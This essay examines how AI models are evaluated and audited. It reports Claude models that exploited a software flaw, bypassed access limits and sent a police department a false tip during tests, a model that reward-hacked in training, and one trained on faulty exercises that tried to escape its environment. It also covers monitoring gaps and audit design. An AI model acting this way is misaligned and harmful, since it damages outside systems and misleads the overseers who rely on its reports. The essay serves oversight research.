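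In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported the results of a second check of the benchmark. Staff took 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, to have serious flaws. OpenAI had picked out tasks that models often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks still make up at least 16% of its 500.

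The first reviewers may have caught fewer flaws than in the example, or all three may have tended to miss the same ones. In one task that survived, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A reviewer who reads the description alongside the official solution may not notice that a programmer without the solution would have no reason to choose that name. A second and third reviewer with the same materials could easily make the same mistake.

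These flaws also put a rough ceiling on benchmark scores. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI also found that leaked answers were raising scores. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, which means their training data had included them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Flawed tests were lowering scores at the same time, and nobody could say how large the combined effect was.

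OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher put the share at 27.4%, while a separate review in which five human engineers checked each task put it at 34.1%.

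Very little of this work needed inside access. The tasks were public, and OpenAI had released its reviewers' ratings. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The company mainly contributed money for hundreds of hours of engineers' time.

If a company looks for flaws only when scores disappoint it, its benchmarks will become biased in its favour even if every correction is right. There is some reason to suspect this of OpenAI, which re-examined SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The second audit is evidence against it, because scores on SWE-bench Pro had just risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a company interested only in good publicity would have left that benchmark alone.

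### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

When models have solved nearly everything on a benchmark, developers need another way to tell how capable they are. Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for AI research, and it began asking its own staff how capable its models were. In 2025, the threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

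In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that none of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. Most of the automated tests for this threshold had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the survey.

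There is a good argument for having programmers test their own company's models. A junior researcher's job includes vague, week-long projects that benchmarks measure poorly, and people who supervise such projects and use the model every day know a lot about where it fails.

But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, zero out of 16 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff thinking the model could do the job. Colleagues also talk to each other, so their answers contain less information than 16 independent ones. And one person may take "replacement" to mean a model that finishes most assigned tasks, while another may take it to mean one that notices when the assignment is a mistake.

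The respondents also know that a "yes" could mean expensive new safeguards or a delay for their employer. A company could also bias the result without any dishonesty by asking only the people who gave the inconvenient answer whether they had understood the question. Some would change their minds, while people who had given the convenient answer out of confusion would not be asked again.

A more convincing test would be to give the model 50 tasks that junior researchers had recently finished, then have reviewers grade the model's work and the researchers' work without knowing which was which. This would cost far more than a survey, but an outsider could repeat it. Newer models have long since surpassed both models in these surveys, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about the method.

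### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Testers also have to watch what a model does to the outside world during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude models had acted on real computer systems without permission. The models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around limits on what they could access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

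Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company called the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but without the names, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word on the impact.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives more detail on one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message about a homicide. The model claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

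Anthropic had been searching its records since the summer because OpenAI had disclosed that several of its own models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. In each case, a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

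Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first search missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic made public on 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published some less serious cases a month later, and the dates suggest that the wider search helped to uncover them. Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models and may have shared some of their blind spots.

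The incidents exposed a gap in how the company monitored its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Staff monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most they only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each challenge can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment.

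Testers had told the models, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. A model told this may treat a real company's server as part of the simulation. Anthropic now also recommends telling models "You should not access the internet" instead of describing the environment in a way that may turn out to be wrong.

These measures were in place for cybersecurity tests before the October report, which covered a wider range of evaluations and everyday internal use. After that report, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic, since customers will use the model to browse the web.

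Testers outside the company have had the same problem. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Employing different testers wouldn't have prevented these incidents, but outsiders helped reveal them. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and preparing files for METR exposed what that search had missed. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic's staff were hiding anything, but they seem not to have looked until someone gave them a reason to.

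### What developers publish and what outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 compared a developer's own model with other companies' models.

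The researchers looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. They scored each report on how much detail it gave about each subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' reports averaged 2.64.

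Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers gathered the sources. They found outside studies by searching for work on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so an outside study had little chance of scoring zero on the subject that brought it into the sample. They scored the developers' reports on all seven subjects, including any that a report never set out to cover. A developer with perfect scores on two subjects and zeros on the other five would average 0.86.

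The scores also measure how fully developers report their tests, not how well they test. A company could test its model thoroughly for bias and publish nothing. The study leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, where developers do much of their most serious testing.

The decline in reporting over time is harder to excuse, because many developers stopped publishing figures they had already shown they could produce. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

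Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the answers fit the pattern in the reports.

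Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but they can't measure the electricity used to train it or find out what its raters earned. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (about 8%) mentioned the working conditions of data workers or moderators, and outside studies added little. This is one reason so little is known about who evaluates models in Pakistan.

### Inside access and its price

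The best argument for in-house testing is that staff can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. An outsider who received the finished model a few months later might have seen odd behaviour, but couldn't have traced it to those three days or undone that training.

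Staff can also run experiments that require control of training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty exercises that had let models cheat in real training or could have done so. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete its task. The company's released models didn't go nearly as far in the same simulations. This is useful evidence that bad exercises can produce dangerous behaviour, and very few outsiders could have gathered it.

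By spring 2026, according to its own account, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than its review system could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in training for longer.

No one had to act in bad faith for this to happen. If an automated monitor raises 100 warnings a day and ten are real, a reviewer who dismisses all 100 will be right 90% of the time and finish early. If the reviewer's team is also waiting to start a training run, each real warning looks like another delay. People running pre-release tests face the same pressure, because asking for another week means asking colleagues to postpone a launch.

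Companies sometimes accept delays. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases or paused some training, but that neither was stopping. An in-house tester can therefore persuade a company to delay work, even though the company is still racing its competitors.

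Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and a team tests it on 100 random prompts. By chance, the score will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. If the team runs the test ten times with fresh prompts and publishes only the best run, the expected score is between 94% and 95%. The published rate of unsafe answers is then little more than half the true rate, even though every answer and grade in that run is genuine. A simple remedy is to decide in advance which run will count and to publish the number of runs.

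AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, which creates a more personal conflict of interest. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper if a bad finding cut the company's value by 5%. Shares also give staff a reason to report problems that could lead to a disaster and ruin the company. But the loss from a delayed launch is immediate, while a disaster may never happen, or may happen after the engineer has sold the shares. Developers could reduce the conflict by keeping testers' bonuses independent of launch dates and by having someone outside the product team review the testers' findings. Some companies in other industries go further and have an audit team report directly to the board.

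In-house results are most believable when they embarrass the company. OpenAI had little to gain by announcing that about 30% of the benchmark it had recommended was broken, nor did Anthropic by reporting that its models had misused government websites. A finding that a model falls just below a risk threshold is less believable because it lets the company avoid expensive safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests that outside assessors focus on re-running tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. To do that, they need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, all of which the developer controls.

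## Internal audit departments in AI companies

An internal audit department is part of the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work it examines. The company's programmers test whether a model is dangerous before its release, and internal auditors check whether the board can rely on those tests and whether the company does what it has promised.

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any audit by a company's own staff. A team that checks a colleague's model and reports to the head of product would fit that meaning, but it would lack the independence that matters here.

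### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, publishes the Three Lines Model, which divides work on risk among three groups. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in fields such as security and compliance, who help the managers but also monitor and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who take no part in running the business and tell the board how well everyone else is handling risk.

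Suppose a research director wants to launch a model that might help someone make a weapon. The director is responsible for that risk. A safety team reviews the test results and can object to the launch. An auditor later checks whether the safety team saw all the results and whether the director added the safeguards the team asked for.

Boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. This governance model has critics, but most listed companies use it, especially in finance.

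### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's best argument for internal audit concerns safety frameworks, in which several developers have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. They might follow the framework's wording while ignoring its purpose. Internal auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading internal documents.

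Auditors could also ask why the company tested for some dangerous abilities and not others, and challenge a convenient reading of the results.

Staff could also report misconduct to internal auditors, who don't answer to management but can lawfully see confidential material. The board would have its own source of information too. Schuett cites the case of OpenAI, whose directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. He concedes that nobody can tell whether internal auditors would have changed what happened.

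Internal audit could delay releases and would be hard to set up. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by weeks or months more. Few people understand both AI and auditing, and there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. His case therefore rests mostly on how the incentives work, with no results yet from an AI company.

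### Four design choices

Schuett left open what such a department would do day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses four choices, starting with which risks to cover.

| Subject of the audit | Typical question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests reveal its dangerous abilities? | Quickly | High |
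| The systems around it | Do logging, access controls and incident response work? | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

An audit of the model examines the source of the danger, but new jailbreaks can make its findings obsolete, and even a well-behaved model can be stolen. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of the work of auditing the systems around the model. They can find out whether a company would notice a successful jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, which makes them cheap but also means they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left a known software flaw unpatched. Outside evaluators already test frontier models, so a new audit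 department would probably add most by starting with the surrounding systems.

The company also has to decide who does the auditing. In-house auditors know the systems and can examine secrets without the secrets leaving the company. Outsiders may still doubt their independence because they are assessing their own company, and an auditor who came from a safety team may end up judging controls they helped to design. Contracting out all the auditing is quick and looks more independent, but it gives another firm sensitive data, and that firm may also want to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a shared arrangement, in which an employee runs the department and brings in specialists for particular audits. This requires settling who is responsible for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo used only contractors in 2018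 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, a schedule that staff can plan for and the company can afford. But major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each can take weeks and pulls safety staff away from their work, so they make most sense after a serious incident. A quick one-off review takes six to eight weeks and supports a weaker conclusion. Software can check some controls continuously, but it is expensive to build and someone has to audit it too.

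A sample plan in the paper allots 100 days to auditing cyber-capability tests, 100 to safety filters, and 80 to incident response. If those are working days for one auditor, the three audits would take that person more than a year, so a department of three people couldn't audit everything every quarter.

The last choice is what auditors may see. Organisation charts and written procedures show what a company intends its staff to do. Auditors can learn from interviews and incident records what staff actually do, which may be very different. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that people systematically failed to follow them. Technical material, such as logs and model weights, is the best evidence about models and systems but also the most dangerous to leak.

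Companies can reduce that danger with supervised rooms, time limits and recordings of what auditors do. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let the outside evaluator Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two of its models. Many audits don't require access to the model weights, since an auditor can check who opened a file without opening it. If a company refuses access that an audit needs, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance.

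### An imagined audit of internal monitoring

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor every internal run of its models, meaning each job in which an employee or an AI agent uses a model. Software saves a transcript of the run, a second model reads it for signs of misuse or escape, and a person gets an alert if anything looks wrong.

The auditor first agrees with managers that "every" includes automated jobs and tests. The next step is to find a complete list of runs. A sample from the monitoring system's own records would be useless, because an unmonitored run would never appear there. The auditor instead uses the scheduler that assigns jobs to computer chips, which lists 400,000 runs for the quarter. (Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when its first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts.)

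The auditor picks 300 runs at random. If 1% of all runs had no monitoring, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such run.

Of the 300 runs, 288 have full transcripts and 12 have none. Three of the 12 went through the monitor, but an automatic rule deleted their transcripts after 30 days. The other nine ran on a new computing cluster where a research team had never turned on logging. The scheduler lists 11,600 runs on that cluster, so at least 2.9% of the quarter's runs had no monitoring.

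Managers respond to a draft by saying that the cluster handled only small experiments. The auditor checks and finds that 700 of the runs used the company's most capable unreleased model. The final report rates the finding as high risk, explains why the promise was false, recommends a fix and names the executive responsible for it. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in the same form, about a routine deletion rule that erased incident data before anyone could investigate.

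The board's risk committee bars the most capable model from the cluster until logging works. It gives the head of security two months to make the scheduler reject any job without logging, and requires the company to keep transcripts for 90 days. A director asks what happened during the 11,600 runs, and nobody knows for certain, although network records might show whether a model reached the internet.

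Three months later, the head of security says the problem is fixed, and the auditor checks. The auditor tries to start a job with logging off, and the scheduler rejects it. A new sample of 300 runs has no gaps. That sample alone supports only the claim that the company monitors at least 99% of runs, but the scheduler's new block is a good reason to think the figure is higher. Finally, the auditor starts a harmless run that imitates an escape attempt. An alert reaches the right person within minutes, and the auditor closes the finding.

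### What companies have disclosed

Microsoft has made the clearest public statement that internal audit covers its frontier AI work. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft's *Corporate Governance Fact Sheet* also lists an independent audit committee on the board. But the framework mentions internal audit only in that one sentence, which doesn't show whether the auditors have ever examined a model's safety tests.

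OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The part on responsibility for risk describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and board oversight, but no internal audit department. In the Three Lines Model, legal and compliance specialists support management, so their reviews aren't a substitute for internal audit.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on outside review. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also has a team that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. Neither the trust nor the team is an audit department that reports to the board and chooses its own subjects from across the company.

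Evidence on the other developers is older. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* scored five companies on whether internal auditors took part in AI governance. Anthropic got 25%, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got zero. In a November edition, the institute found that Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention internal or external audit functions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 12 companies zero for internal audit.

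These studies score what companies write rather than what they do. As large listed companies, Google and Meta almost certainly have internal auditors for their finances. Those auditors may look at AI safety too, but no developer appears to have published an internal audit of a frontier model's safety.

Rules may push AI companies towards having an internal audit department. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to tell the board whether their risk processes are adequate. The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, and companies can choose how to staff the role. A White House accord also calls for internal controls and a board committee.

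### Whether a salaried auditor can be independent

The obvious objection is that internal auditors can't be independent of the company that pays them. A harsh report could hurt their chances of promotion, and they have to keep working with the colleagues they criticise.

Having internal auditors report to the board helps if the board alone can dismiss the head of audit or set that person's pay, because a research director then can't punish an auditor directly. But Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors. Board members may also want a quick launch as much as the executives do.

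Managers who can't fire an auditor could still retaliate for a harsh report by refusing to replace people who leave the audit team. A protected budget guards against this. The EU code calls for companies to give people with risk duties enough staff, money, computing power and information. A board could go further and fix the audit budget for several years, so that a cut would need an open vote.

Outside reviewers can check some of the auditors' work. Anthropic had METR review its analysis of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions rather than on the underlying evidence, so the check was fairly weak. In the imagined audit, an outsider could do better by drawing another 300 runs from the scheduler.

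Together these measures probably make an internal auditor much more independent than the team that built the model, but less independent than an outsider with no stake in the company. This matters more when a finding depends on judgement. Missing logs are hard to explain away, but a loyal employee deciding whether safeguards are "adequate" may give the company the benefit of the doubt.

The public learns the results of internal audits only if the company publishes them. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish risk summaries for newly released models, but Anthropic notes that summaries for models in internal use go to the state confidentially. The law also requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement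 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law may even discourage thorough audits. A company can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and an internal report documenting a violation would be useful evidence against it. The developer in the imagined audit could fix its cluster without ever admitting that 11,600 runs had gone unmonitored. A board that wanted outsiders to trust its auditors could publish each year how many serious findings they made and how many remain open, which would help attackers very little.

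## How an auditor's pay and selection change the findings

An internal auditor depends on the company for a salary. An outside auditor may depend on it almost as much if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Measuring how much this affects the findings is hard because it requires knowing what an honest audit would have found. A field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat measured this effect.

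### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors visited each factory three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. They needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

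Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

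Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings put only 19% in that range. A made-up reading just under the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

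Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. The difference shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear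 from an honest report. When a reading was over ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings just over the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but there was no randomised comparison to confirm this. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. A flat fee from a common pool won't stop factories from seeking out a lenient auditor if they can still choose who audits them. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and without repeat readings an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent numbers.

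### When a soft report pays

A simple formula describes the auditor's temptation. Softening a report pays when:

p × F > q × L

Here p is the chance that an honest report loses the client, F is the value of that client's future fees, q is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is the penalty if they do.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator expects $2 million in future fees from an AI developer and thinks a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. Softening the report avoids an expected loss of $1 million (0.5 × $2 million). But the softening has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000 (0.05 × $10 million). The evaluator therefore gains $500,000 on average by softening the report, even though the penalty is five times the fees.

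Each of the Gujarat reforms mainly changes one term. The sizes of the changes below are also invented.

| Reform | Term it changes | Gain from softening | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Assign auditors at random | p falls from 50% to 5% | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Pay a flat fee from a common pool | F falls from $2 million to $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
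| Repeat a random share of the tests | q rises from 5% to 20% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cut pay or withdraw licences for inaccuracy | L rises from $10 million to $25 million | $1 million | $1.25 million |

The common-pool row applies only if the developer no longer chooses the evaluator. If it still does, F stays at $2 million even when the pool pays the fees.

In the example, any one of these changes makes honesty more profitable for the evaluator than softening the findings, but the bribe needed to reverse that varies. With random assignment alone, honesty is worth $400,000 more to the evaluator, so a side payment or the promise of a job worth more than that would make softening more profitable again. If someone also repeats 20% of the tests, the bribe has to exceed $1.9 million.

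The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows what can happen when F is large. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The penalty was enormous, since Andersen collapsed soon after Enron did. Either its leaders thought exposure was very unlikely, or they cared more about their own income from the client than about the firm's survival. In both cases, a larger penalty on the firm would probably have done little to deter them.

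The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to investigate and fine auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. In the formula, these changes raise q and L and lower F. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but according to Duflo and colleagues, the act left this out.

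The formula leaves out any gain from a reputation for accuracy, which existed in Gujarat but was evidently too small to keep most auditors honest. It also makes auditors look more calculating than they usually are. An auditor who has worked closely with a client for years may be as lenient as a loyal employee, without thinking about fees. An evaluator who takes no money from the developer can still have something to lose, such as access to its next model.

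### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over who paid for an AI test concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard, unpublished maths problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems. Other models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

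A month later, a contractor for Epoch AI explained what this meant in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed secrecy agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to prevent leaks. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work, and nobody had told the contractors in December either.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It had asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before o3 launched. The contract allowed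 Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it had told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check this. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers can run the test whenever they like, they can keep whichever version of a model scores best. After enough rounds, the score will overstate the model's general ability. OpenAI staff have denied using the problems to train o3 or to guide its development.

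Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January that the set of 50 problems with held-back solutions was still in development, so it couldn't have provided an independent check of the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own even these problems and see the questions, though not the answers.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and got a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap between this score and OpenAI's own has several possible innocent explanations. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools around the model or more computing power per question. It also notes that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. The model was different too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had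 tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that every released version was smaller (Business Ghana). OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December that matched Epoch AI's result, according to Gülen (2025).

The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating. It does show that the 25% described a model and settings that the public never got.

Results for later models give a rough check on whether OpenAI's access to the solutions helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the main set whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions it didn't have. The second group had only 53 problems, so the figures are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 percentage points to an advantage of about 25. On the hardest problems, the model solved 25% of those OpenAI had and 55% of those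 OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's headline figure, so OpenAI's funding doesn't seem to have made the evaluator lenient. But the funding gave OpenAI ownership of the test, access that rival developers didn't have, and control over when the public learned of the arrangement. An auditor can therefore be independent while its test gives one company an advantage.

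Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The benchmark's web page now states that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it. When the developer xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no secrecy agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

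The problems themselves also contained errors, which disclosure did not fix. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Both disputed o3 scores came from the uncorrected problems.

### A common fund for assessments

Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath. Evaluators who want to avoid developers' money often have few alternatives, because charitable funding is limited and unpredictable.

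Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million a year, similar to what large listed US companies pay for financial audits.

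The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, set minimum qualifications, approve testing methods, and move evaluators to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. If this worked as intended, a developer that disliked a report could no longer punish the evaluator by hiring another, so both p and F would fall.

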